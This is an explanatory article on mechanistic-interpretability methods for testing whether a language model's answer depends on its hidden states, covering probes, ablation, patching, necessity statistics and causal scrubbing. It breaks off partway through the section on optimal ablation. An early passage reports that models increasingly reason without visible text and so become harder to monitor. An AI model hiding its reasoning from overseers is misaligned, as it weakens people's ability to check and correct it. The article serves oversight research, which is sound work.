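# Testing whether a model's answer depends on its internal states: ablation, skipping, patching and bottleneck designs

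## What it means for an answer to need an internal state

A neural network computes an answer through a long series of intermediate lists of numbers, called hidden states. A hidden state often contains something that looks like a step of reasoning. For example, when a language model completes "(3 + 4) × 2 =" with 14, researchers may be able to read the number 7 from one of its hidden states. The model may have added first and then multiplied that 7 by 2, or the 7 may be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. Inspecting the state can't distinguish these cases, so researchers change it while the network runs and see what happens to the answer.

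These tests belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes as reverse engineering the computations that networks have learned. Ablation overwrites a state to remove its contribution. Patching replaces the state with the one the model produced on a different input. Skipping omits the computation that would have produced the state, and a bottleneck design closes the other routes by which information could reach the answer.

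Such tests matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. Among other things, the institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without written working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems of about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without visible text to some architecture changes and to lower perplexity, which means the base model predicts text better. If nobody can read a model's steps, checking a claim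 that it took a particular hidden step requires a test on its hidden states.

### From input to answer in a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. At the start, the vector says little more than which token stands there. The network then applies a stack of layers, often several dozen. At every position each layer reads the current vector, computes an update and adds it on. If h(l, t) is the hidden state at position t after layer l, then

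h(l, t) = h(l − 1, t) + attention output + MLP output.

This running sum is the residual stream. Layers add to it rather than overwrite it, so whatever an early layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A state deep in the network can therefore contain a lot of information that no later part of the network uses.

The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately, while attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head forms a query vector at the current position and compares it with a key vector at that position and at every earlier one. The better the match, the more weight that position gets. The head then uses these weights to average the positions' value vectors and adds a transformed version of the result to the stream. In the sum above, a head at the "=" sign could fetch information from the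 positions of the 3, the 4 and the 2.

After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score for every possible next token. The whole computation from input to scores is called a forward pass. To write a longer text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again. In the usual language model, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so appending a token doesn't change the earlier keys and values. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again. The cache matters for testing because it carries information from earlier positions to later ones, in addition to the tokens themselves. If a researcher overwrites the state at one position after layer 10, the keys and values that layers 1 to 10 computed there don't change, and other positions may already have used them.

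When a model reasons in writing, it must choose a single token at each step. Some newer models instead feed a hidden state, called a latent thought, back in as the next input. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts*, Gatmiry, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to form latent thoughts on parity problems, graph reachability and multi-digit addition, starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones. The method matched or beat others that also require supervision of the intermediate steps. Because the training signal came only from the final answers, no one specified what the latent thoughts should hold, and a researcher who wants to know whether the answer depends on them must overwrite them or leave them out.

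### Four questions about a state

Suppose a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a variable from hidden states, and the probe recovers the 7 almost without error. This shows that the state encodes the variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, class this as a finding of association, meaning that knowing the state improves one's guess about the variable. The result supports the claim that the variable is decodable at that layer, but not that the layer computes it, and still less that the answer depends on it.

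Whether the state passes the variable on is a separate question. The 7 may lie in a part of the vector that no later layer uses, in which case changing it to an 8 changes nothing downstream. If later states do change, the variable has been passed on, but it may still not affect the answer. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it. Mueller expects such cases to be common in neural networks, where many paths run in parallel. So even if a state affects a later state, and the later state affects the answer, one still has to test whether the first state affects the answer.

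Another question is whether the network normally uses the variable, meaning that in an ordinary run, with nothing overwritten, it computes the answer partly from that variable. The last is whether the answer would fail without it. These two questions can have different answers, though people tend to treat them as one. A network might compute 14 both by doubling 7 and by adding 6 and 8, then combine the results. It uses the 7 but would still get 14 without it. Conversely, a crude overwrite can ruin an answer even if the network doesn't normally use the variable stored there, because the overwrite can push the network into a condition it never meets in practice.

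### Interventions, necessity and sufficiency

Questions about what would happen need a notation that keeps them apart from questions about what tends to go together. Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, writes do(h := h′) for an intervention. The experimenter sets the state h to the value h′, whatever value it would have taken, and the rest of the network computes as usual. Compare

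P(y | h = h′) and P(y | do(h := h′)).

The left expression describes runs in which the state happened to have the value h′, but the input and many other states were different too. In the right expression, only the chosen state and whatever follows from it have changed.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, measure the influence of a state by its indirect effect. They take some score m of the output, such as the probability of the correct token, and subtract its value under the intervention from its value in the normal run on the same input:

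indirect effect = m(normal run) − m(run with do(h := h′)).

Running this comparison in two directions tests for necessity and sufficiency. Both tests use a clean input, on which the network gives the answer of interest, and a corrupted input, on which it does not. The necessity test starts from the clean run and removes the state's information, for instance by replacing the state's value with the one from the corrupted run. If the network no longer gives the answer, the state was necessary under those conditions. The sufficiency test starts from the corrupted run and restores only the state's clean value. If the answer returns, the state was sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that neither result implies the other.

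In a toy network, the input x is 0 or 1, and two hidden states, a and b, each copy it. Three versions of the network compute the output y as a, a OR b, and a AND b. In all three, y equals x on every ordinary input and a probe reads x perfectly from both states, but intervening on the hidden states distinguishes the versions.

| How the output is built | Removing a (x = 1, set a to 0) | Restoring only a (x = 0, set a to 1) | Verdict on a |
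|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | y falls to 0 | y returns to 1 | necessary and sufficient |
| y = a OR b | y stays at 1 | y returns to 1 | sufficient, not necessary |
| y = a AND b | y falls to 0 | y stays at 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

In the top row, b encodes x just as well as a does but has no effect on anything. In the OR network, removing either a or b alone does nothing because the other still holds a 1. A researcher who removes one state at a time will find both unnecessary and may conclude that neither matters, although removing both changes the answer. Mueller calls this overdetermination and regards it as a built-in weakness of tests that check only whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. In the AND network, restoration tests are misleading instead. Restoring a alone does nothing because b still has the corrupted value, so someone who ran only restoration tests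 would miss both states.

The OR network also shows the difference between observing a = 0 and setting it with do(a := 0). In ordinary runs, a is 0 only when x is 0, so the output is always 0 when a is 0. But on the input x = 1, do(a := 0) leaves the output at 1.

The state b in the OR network is a bypass, a route from input to answer that does not go through a. If b is held at 0, a becomes necessary, because the network can no longer produce the answer without it. A claim that a is necessary is therefore incomplete without a description of what the other routes were doing. Those routes may also change when a is removed, because of self-repair, in which other components contribute more after an ablation.

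Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for these patterns in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. One task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used the two kinds of test to sort the connections between the model's components. A connection counted as part of an AND gate if it showed up only when they corrupted it, and as part of an OR gate if it showed up only when they restored it. They called connections that showed up both ways ADDER, because such inputs add their effects together. Then they cut one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. For AND gates, one cut changed the predictions about as much as two. For OR gates, a single cut changed them little, and for ADDER gates, the second cut made them considerably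 worse.

Some of this follows from how the connections were sorted, since a connection was labeled OR partly because corrupting it made no difference. The functions of the components feeding each gate are more informative. OR gates received their inputs almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions, as one would expect if OR gates are backups and AND gates combine separate pieces of information. The ADDER pattern shows that the toy network is too simple. A residual stream is a sum, so removing one of its terms will often weaken an answer without destroying it.

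### The probability of necessity

Over a set of prompts a state may be decisive for some and irrelevant for others. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a measure that suits this case, the probability of necessity. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2013), a paper that first appeared in 2000, define it for a cause X and an effect Y as

PN = P(Y would be false if X were false | X and Y are both true).

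For a hidden state, let the cause X be that the state keeps its natural value and the effect Y be that the answer is correct. The probability of necessity (PN) is then the share of correctly answered prompts on which the answer would have been wrong without the state's information. Among prompts answered wrongly without that information, the probability of sufficiency is the share that would be answered correctly if it were restored.

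Say a model answers 800 of 1,000 arithmetic problems correctly, and 320 after a researcher overwrites the state. If the overwrite never turns a wrong answer into a right one, a simple formula applies, which *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) gives for effects that run in only one direction. With the state intact in every normal run, it reduces to

PN = (0.80 − 0.32) / 0.80 = 0.60.

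The state was necessary for 60 percent of the correct answers. This figure is easy to confuse with the drop in accuracy, which was 48 percentage points.

Without the assumption, the two accuracies determine only a range for PN. At the upper extreme, the overwrite corrects all 200 answers that were wrong before, so only 120 of the original 800 correct answers survive and PN is 680/800, or 0.85. The general bounds in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation* (2026) give the same interval, from 0.60 to 0.85. Epidemiologists often can't narrow such a range, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. A researcher with a network can run each prompt with and without the overwrite and count the correct answers that become wrong. This requires keeping the results for each prompt, not just the two averages. The count applies only to the overwrite that was tried, and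 another replacement value might have given a different number.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, applied a related measure to written reasoning. They took a chain of steps that led to a correct answer, replaced one step with an alternative, had a model write the rest again several times, and scored the results. They deleted steps whose replacement did little harm. On GSM-8k, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, this cut Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct's reasoning from an average of 8.1 steps to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90 to 97 percent. Most of the written steps were evidently unnecessary, and there is no reason to assume that hidden steps are different.

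### Needed by what, and for what

The word "necessary" can express claims of very different strength. The narrowest is that this trained network needed this state on this run. If overwriting the state on a single prompt makes the answer fail, that supports the narrowest claim, but only for that particular overwrite. Joshi and colleagues use the example of a model that complied with a harmful request. One may be able to show that a certain change to a hidden state would have produced a refusal in that forward pass, but this would not show what the same change would do on another prompt.

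A broader claim is that the network needs the state for its accuracy over a task. The evidence for this claim is an average over many prompts, so the claim applies to prompts like those. For example, the network might not need the state for arithmetic with small numbers, because it has memorised the answers, but might need it for larger numbers. An average can also hide how the need varies between kinds of problem. A probability of necessity (PN) of 0.60 could mean that the state is necessary for one kind of problem and unnecessary for another, or that it is needed equally often for every kind.

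The strongest claim is that any network that solves the task needs such a state. No amount of ablation on one network can establish this. The toy networks all solve the same task, but a is necessary in only two of the three. For (3 + 4) × 2, a network could compute 3 × 2 and 4 × 2 and add the results, reaching 14 without computing 7. Any network that answers such problems reliably must get information about all three numbers to the output, but the task does not determine what form that information takes. Many researchers suspect that networks trained on similar tasks settle on similar internal features, an idea known as the universality hypothesis. If it is right, a result from one network is a fair guide to others, but that would not show that the task requires the state.

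Training a second network that lacks the state comes closer to testing the strong claim. If that network succeeds, the claim is false, but its failure would not prove the claim, because training may have missed a way to produce the answer without the state.

A state can also help a network learn and then become unnecessary. In *Do Recommenders Need to Think in Words?*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2026) built a system that recommends products. During training, a small added module performed several latent reasoning steps on the language model's hidden state, and the training corrected the model at every step. The model kept its accuracy after they removed the module. On three Amazon benchmarks, the system put the right product among its top ten suggestions 4 to 5 percent more often, in relative terms, than a baseline trained on written reasoning. The finished model did not need the latent steps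 to answer, but correcting each step during training had improved its accuracy. A test that only removed the steps from the finished model would not have detected this benefit.

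## Choosing the state, the task and the measure

The claim that a network needs a state is too vague to test until someone fills in the details. One template covers them:

Removing information I at site S, with named other routes open or closed, lowers measure M by at least d on inputs P.

For a model that completes problems such as "(34 + 52) × 7 =", one version of the claim would be that removing the sum from the residual stream at the closing bracket after layer 12 lowers accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. This claim would cover problems with two-digit addends and a one-digit multiplier, tested while later positions can still read both addends. If the researcher also stopped later positions from reading the addends, removing the sum might lower accuracy much more, but that would be evidence for a different claim.

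Joshi and colleagues want interpretability papers to state the estimand, which is the exact quantity a method targets, along with the interventions that measure it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and needed hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The threshold d in the template makes the hypothesis refutable. Without it, any fall would count as support, and a researcher who found no fall could blame the small sample.

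Researchers don't know in advance which layer to examine, so Heimersheim and Nanda separate exploratory experiments, which sweep over many sites to generate hypotheses, from confirmatory experiments, which test a hypothesis. A filled-in template belongs to the confirmatory stage, ideally with prompts that were not used in the search.

### From a whole layer to one direction

The coarsest site is a whole layer, for example the vectors at every position after layer 12. Within one forward pass, the later layers compute everything from these vectors. Replacing them all with vectors from unrelated text will ruin the answer whatever algorithm the network uses, so the result provides no evidence about which algorithm that is.

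Overwriting the vector at a single position after a single layer is more informative. If overwriting the vector at the closing bracket changes the answer, the vector held something the answer depends on at that depth. That may have been the sum, but the vector probably also encodes that a bracket has closed and that the text is arithmetic, and the test can't separate these. A researcher can also overwrite only what one attention head or one MLP adds to the residual stream, which ties the effect to a component. If the answer doesn't change, that is then weaker evidence against dependence, because another component may write the same information.

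The most fine-grained place to intervene is a single direction in the state. If v is a vector of length 1, the dot product v · h is the coordinate of the state h along v, and the researcher can change that number without changing the rest of h. This tests a single variable, provided that v is the direction that represents it. Researchers often take v from a probe, which is risky. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) measures how much, on average, swapping a direction's coordinate between two inputs changes the output. It concludes that linear probes fitted without regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small, tend to find features that do not behave under intervention as the probe suggests. So if changing the coordinate has no effect, either the network doesn't use the variable or the probe has found a direction that the network doesn't use.

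Grain also matters when researchers test connections between components. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits (small sets of connections that carry out a behaviour) for a copying task in five language models. A fine test kept only the connections that the search had selected. A coarse test kept every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search had rejected, which inflated apparent accuracy by up to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with coarse sites and moving to finer ones, ending with single connections to find out which components affect each other directly.

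### Reading the state with a probe

Before intervening, a researcher checks that the site holds the information. For the sum, the probe can be a linear regression that predicts a + b from the state, fitted on some problems and scored on others. A good score is weak evidence unless it is compared with baselines. Nor does a poor score prove that the sum is absent, since the network may store it in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

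One baseline runs the same regression on the raw inputs, without the network. The sum is a linear function of the two addends, so if the state merely holds 34 and 52, the regression can compute 86 even if the network never added them. The baseline would also recover the sum, showing that the regression can do the addition. The last digit of the sum would be a better target because it is not a linear function of the addends. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) includes a baseline of this kind, using identical probes on standard descriptors of each molecule. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both the most frequent label and a classifier trained on the text of the question.

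Probes can also memorise. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag, the same one wherever the word appeared. A probe can only learn such a control task by memorising which tag goes with which word. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On states from ELMo, an early language model, they found:

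| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network (MLP) | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the MLP could have reached its score largely by memorising. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2 against 96.6) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

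*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble natural language, in which a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) adds that they suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. For the sum, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the problems and check that the probe's accuracy falls to chance.

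Another baseline is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Belinkov's review cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features, and in *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) some intermediate quantities of a digit-extraction task were highly decodable before training began. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, keep the trained network and change the probe's target instead. They trained a language model on programs that steer a robot around a grid, then trained a probe to decode the intermediate states of the grid, which never appeared in the training text. A second probe on the same model had to decode the states that would have followed if the commands had meant something else. If these alternative states are at least as easy to probe, a better score on the true states must come partly from what the model learned.

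### Readable but unused

These baselines can show that a variable is available in the network's states, but not that the network's answer depends on that variable. Belinkov's explanation is that researchers train the probe separately, on states recorded from an already trained network, so the measurement never uses the network's own predictions.

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether a probe could detect a variable that the network could not have needed for its task. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For some models, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one such model's internal states with 82.79 percent accuracy, compared with 82.93 percent for a model trained on the same amount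 of ordinary text and 50 percent for guessing.

Much of this information came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random word vectors instead, the probe identified tense much less accurately, but its accuracy was still about the same whether or not the task could use tense (63.75 and 63.07 percent).

They then ran a test without natural language, in which a model had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. The researchers inserted the letter c into half of the strings at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Models with smaller hidden states encoded less of it and did just as well on the task, which suggests that a network with spare capacity keeps information it doesn't need. These were small recurrent networks, but the residual stream gives no reason to expect a different result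 in transformers, because information stays in it unless a layer cancels it.

### Whether the task could need the state

An intervention can show that a model needs an internal state only if answering the test questions requires that state. Ravichander and colleagues warn that a dataset is an imperfect proxy for a task and may not require every ability that people associate with the task.

The difficulty of the task is the easiest thing to check. There are only 729 problems of the form (a + b) × c with digits from 1 to 9, so a network may have memorised them all. Making a and b two-digit numbers raises the count to 72,900. Questions can also be so hard that the model already answers at chance, in which case removing a state can't make its performance meaningfully worse.

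Shortcuts are harder to spot. In another version of the string task, the letter c appeared exactly when the two strings began with the same letter, so a model could answer by looking for c without comparing the first letters. Hiding part of the input can reveal shortcuts. If a model does equally well on multiple-choice questions when it sees only the options, those questions can't show that the model needs a state computed from the question.

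Training a second network without the state is another check, but it takes more compute. The second network should get the same data and amount of training as the first. When the state consists of latent thoughts, the second network can receive dummy tokens instead, which are uninformative vectors that keep the extra computation but remove the content. Even if the second network does as well as the first, the first may still rely on the state, so this check can't replace intervening on the state directly.

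### Choosing the measure

The two simplest measures are accuracy and the share of answers that change. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right, and overwriting the state makes 8 correct answers wrong, corrects 8 wrong ones and turns 4 wrong answers into different wrong ones. Accuracy stays at 80 percent, although 20 percent of the answers have changed. If the model samples its answers at random, two normal runs will also disagree on some problems, and the researcher has to compare the 20 percent with that rate of disagreement.

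Other measures use the scores that the network gives to possible next tokens, called logits. The logit difference is the score of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. KL divergence compares the whole probability distribution p of the normal run with the distribution q after the overwrite:

KL = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)].

It is zero when the two are identical. Suppose the only possible answers to "(3 + 4) × 2 =" are 14, 11 (from ignoring the brackets) and 7 (from stopping halfway).

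| Run | Scores for 14, 11, 7 | Answer | Logit difference, 14 minus 11 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5, 2, 0 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Overwrite A | 3, 2.5, 0 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Overwrite B | 5, 2, 6 | 7 | 3 | 1.23 |

Accuracy does not detect that overwrite A has almost erased the model's preference for 14 over 11, and the logit difference does not detect that overwrite B has made the answer wrong. KL divergence detects both changes, but it would also detect an unimportant shift between "14" and "fourteen".

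For exploratory work, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most. Each layer adds to the residual stream, and the logit difference is roughly linear in that sum, so it shows partial contributions. Probabilities distort these contributions, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. In restoration tests, the run starts with a high score for the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model lowers that score, which can look like a partial recovery in the logit difference, so one should also check the two answers' scores separately. In a confirmatory test, accuracy is often the better choice, because the claim is usually about whether the model gets the question right.

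### What a "no effect" result requires

Much depends on the number of questions. Take a benchmark with 191 questions on which the model scores 80 percent. The 95 percent margin of error on that score is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 191) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points. If a researcher treated the scores with and without the overwrite as independent, the margin on their difference would be 8.0 points. But both runs answered the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends working with the difference on each question, which here is −1 if a right answer becomes wrong, +1 if a wrong one becomes right, and 0 otherwise. If 10 percent of answers change correctness, in roughly equal numbers each way, the margin is

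1.96 × √(0.10 / 191) = 0.045,

or 4.5 points.

Suppose 19 answers change, 11 from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls by 1.6 points. McNemar's test considers only the answers that changed. If each change were a coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 8 would occur about 65 percent of the time, so the fall is far from significant. But the 95 percent interval runs from a rise of 2.9 points to a fall of 6.0, so a researcher who reports "no effect" has not ruled out a fall that large. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, or a permutation test, on the individual answers as a stronger design than its own comparison of averages from three runs.

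*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points out that failing to find a difference doesn't establish that there is none. But with thousands of trials, even a trivial effect becomes statistically significant. An equivalence test addresses both problems. The researcher chooses a margin δ below which an effect wouldn't matter, and declares the two conditions equivalent only if the 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −δ and +δ. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level.

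The threshold d in the template can serve as the margin. The result supports the claim if the whole interval for the fall lies above d, and refutes it if the whole interval lies below d. In the example, the 90 percent interval runs from a rise of 2.2 points to a fall of 5.3 points. If d is 5 points, the interval includes it, so the result neither supports nor refutes the claim. With a margin of 3 points, the experiment could not have shown equivalence even if equal numbers of answers had changed in each direction, because the interval would still have extended 3.8 points either way.

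Miller's formula gives the size of benchmark needed to detect a real effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 3-point fall when 10 percent of answers change, one needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 870 questions.

This assumes the questions are independent. When several questions share a passage, the real uncertainty is larger. In Miller's data, the corrected standard error for one reading benchmark was three times the naive one. If the model samples its answers, averaging several answers per question reduces the noise.

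Researchers should fix the margin before seeing the results, since the verdict can depend on it. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 5 of 10 pairs of models were equivalent at a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all 10 at 0.03. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) derives the margin from the intended use of the result. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on hidden states, labels its 7-point margin exploratory because it adopted the margin after the main outcomes were known. Probe thresholds should also be set in advance. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) does this, and runs the removal test only on variables that pass the threshold and beat the shuffled controls.

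A null result is also more convincing if the same procedure detects an effect that is known to exist. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) builds on a method that includes such positive controls and also compares two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero. For an ablation, the positive control could be to overwrite the addends themselves, which should make the answer wrong.

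A number called the seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the initial weights. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* found a significant difference between two networks that differed only in their seeds. A comparison between ways of training, such as training with and without the state, therefore needs several seeds for each, although a claim about one finished network doesn't. Testing the networks on more questions doesn't remove the need for more seeds.

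### Dead salmon

Even careful statistics can mislead if they compare a result with the wrong alternative. In one neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found regions of its brain that predicted social emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem, because its methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

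One risk is false positives from running many tests. A sweep over 32 layers and 20 positions covers 640 sites, and if none of them matters, about 32 will still appear significant at the 5 percent level. Retesting the best candidates on new prompts removes most of these, but it doesn't rule out real effects that a random network would also show.

For that, Méloux and colleagues propose applying the whole method to B randomised networks and computing

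p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

Twenty randomised networks are enough to reach p = 0.048. The study used 100 to test probes on BERT, an early Google language model. Probes for whether a film review was positive did better than chance at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained network from the random ones at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did better on the trained network than on the random ones only in the middle layers. The other layers may still contain part-of-speech information, since much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

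The method can also give a positive result. Méloux and colleagues also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of named places. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained model's last layers explained clearly more than the random ones, so training had added something.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the fixes for these failures so far, such as random baselines, are already statistical remedies, which researchers have introduced one at a time. This is their reply to the objection that the failures call for better methods rather than more statistics. A more serious limit is that beating a random network shows only that training produced the information, not that the answer depends on it. A closer baseline for an ablation is to overwrite random directions and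 check whether overwriting the chosen direction does more damage.

They trace the false positives to a deeper cause: the evidence often fits several explanations equally well. In their example, the OR network from the previous section, "a alone", "b alone" and "both" all score perfectly if an explanation is judged only by whether the parts it names can reproduce the normal output. Restoring each state separately settles the matter, but preferring the simplest explanation doesn't, because a and b are interchangeable. Until someone has run that test, they recommend reporting that either path suffices, without choosing between them.

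## Removing a whole state or route

An ablation has to replace the state with another vector, because the later layers still need an input. The result therefore combines the effect of losing what the state held with the effect of the replacement on those layers.

### Running an ablation

Take the claim that a model needs the state at the closing bracket after layer 12 to complete "(34 + 52) × 7 =". The test has four steps:

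1. Run the model normally on each test prompt and record the answer and the scores.
2. Compute the replacement vector, usually from a separate set of prompts.
3. Run the test prompts again. When layer 12 finishes, a short piece of code (a hook) overwrites the vector at the bracket, and layers 13 onwards compute as usual from the new vector.
4. Compare the two runs, prompt by prompt, on the chosen measure.

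A useful check on the code is to run the hook with the state's own value, which should change nothing. Kousar and Zia (2026) ran this check on image classifiers in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* and got identical predictions, with a KL divergence below one millionth.

The effect of zeroing a module depends on the positions at which it is zeroed. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Retrieval and competition*, studied a small protein language model that nearly always predicts the amino acid methionine at the start of a protein. They hid the first amino acid and zeroed each attention and MLP module at that position only. Zeroing the last layer's attention broke the prediction in 91 percent of sequences, and no other module had a widespread effect. When they zeroed modules at every position, several early MLPs were also necessary, because they build the state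 at a start-of-sequence marker that the last layer reads.

### Zero, mean, noise and resampling

Zero ablation replaces the state with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Gaussian replacement draws random numbers with the same mean and spread as the state's ordinary values. Resample ablation uses the state's value on a different, randomly chosen input. Some studies instead add noise to the original value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) classes this as only a partial ablation, since the noisy value still depends on the input.

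Zero looks like the natural way to represent absence, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for a component. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and one of its units varies between 4 and 6. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the unit be 6 when the answer is yes and 4 when it is no, equally often. A later layer computes

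score = 3(a − 5) + r,

where a is the unit's value and r is evidence from the rest of the network, +4 for yes and −4 for no. The model answers yes if the score is positive. Since r alone always gives the right answer, the model doesn't need the unit.

| Replacement | Value of the unit | Score when the answer is yes | Score when the answer is no | Correct answers | Average squared change in score |
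|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 or 4 | +7 | −7 | 100% | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | −11 | −19 | 50% | 234 |
| Mean | 5 | +4 | −4 | 100% | 9 |
| Gaussian | 5 ± 1 | +4 ± 3 | −4 ± 3 | 91% | 18 |
| Resample | 4 or 6 | +1 or +7 | −7 or −1 | 100% | 18 |

The later layer is tuned to a two-valued unit that stays near 5, so a 0 acts as a "no" five times stronger than any the network normally produces. Zero ablation therefore turns every yes into a no, and a researcher would conclude that half the answers need the unit when none of them do. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that for such units, zero is neutral only if it is the midpoint between the two values, which is rare for units specialised to a task.

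Using the mean does no harm here because the later layer is linear. But the unit is never 5 on ordinary inputs, and a layer that computed (a − 5)² would output 0 instead of its usual 1. Gaussian replacement causes errors because some draws fall well below 4 or above 6. When the state is a vector, drawing each coordinate separately, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does, also breaks the correlations between coordinates. Resampling always supplies a value that the network has produced, though often one that goes with a different answer.

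The dataset used to compute a mean or draw a resampled value affects what the ablation tests. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that both methods delete the information that varies across the dataset and preserve what is constant. For example, an average over arithmetic problems still encodes that the text is arithmetic, while an average over general web text does not.

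### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* defends resampling because researchers usually want to test whether a state holds information relevant to the task. If it holds none, the network may still depend on the state staying in its usual range, but it should not matter which input the value came from. Resampling uses a value from a random other input, which keeps the state in that range and breaks its link with the current prompt. Filling the state with enormous numbers would test whether later layers ignore it altogether, and almost any state would fail that test.

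Causal scrubbing extends this idea to a whole explanation of how a network works. Suppose that, under the explanation, the state at the closing bracket passes on only the sum. Then replacing that state in "(34 + 52) × 7 =" with the one from "(40 + 46)" should leave the model's answer at 602, because both sums are 86. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network, working backwards from the output. When the explanation assigns a variable to a component, the algorithm takes the component's value from a random input that has the same value for that variable. When a component is irrelevant under the explanation, its value can come from any input. If the explanation is right, the average loss should hardly change.

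This standard is hard to meet. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) settled for mean ablation after early results showed that even one of causal scrubbing's conditions was much harder to satisfy. A wrong explanation can still pass, because the method can't distinguish between explanations that give the same outputs through different internal steps, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) notes. For example, a state that held twice the sum would also pass the test above, since inputs with the same sum have the same doubled sum.

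### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson distinguish two ways that a replacement can harm a model's performance. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers would have used. Spoofing adds false information, so that later layers process the input as if it were a different one, or receive a contradictory combination that never occurred in training. Jedryszek and Crook's protein model illustrates the difference. Removing the signal for a token's position in any single layer left the methionine prediction intact, but supplying the signal for a wrong position drew attention away from the marker on which the prediction depended.

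To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's value with the constant that minimises expected loss:

a* = argmin over a of E[ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ], with x drawn from the task's inputs.

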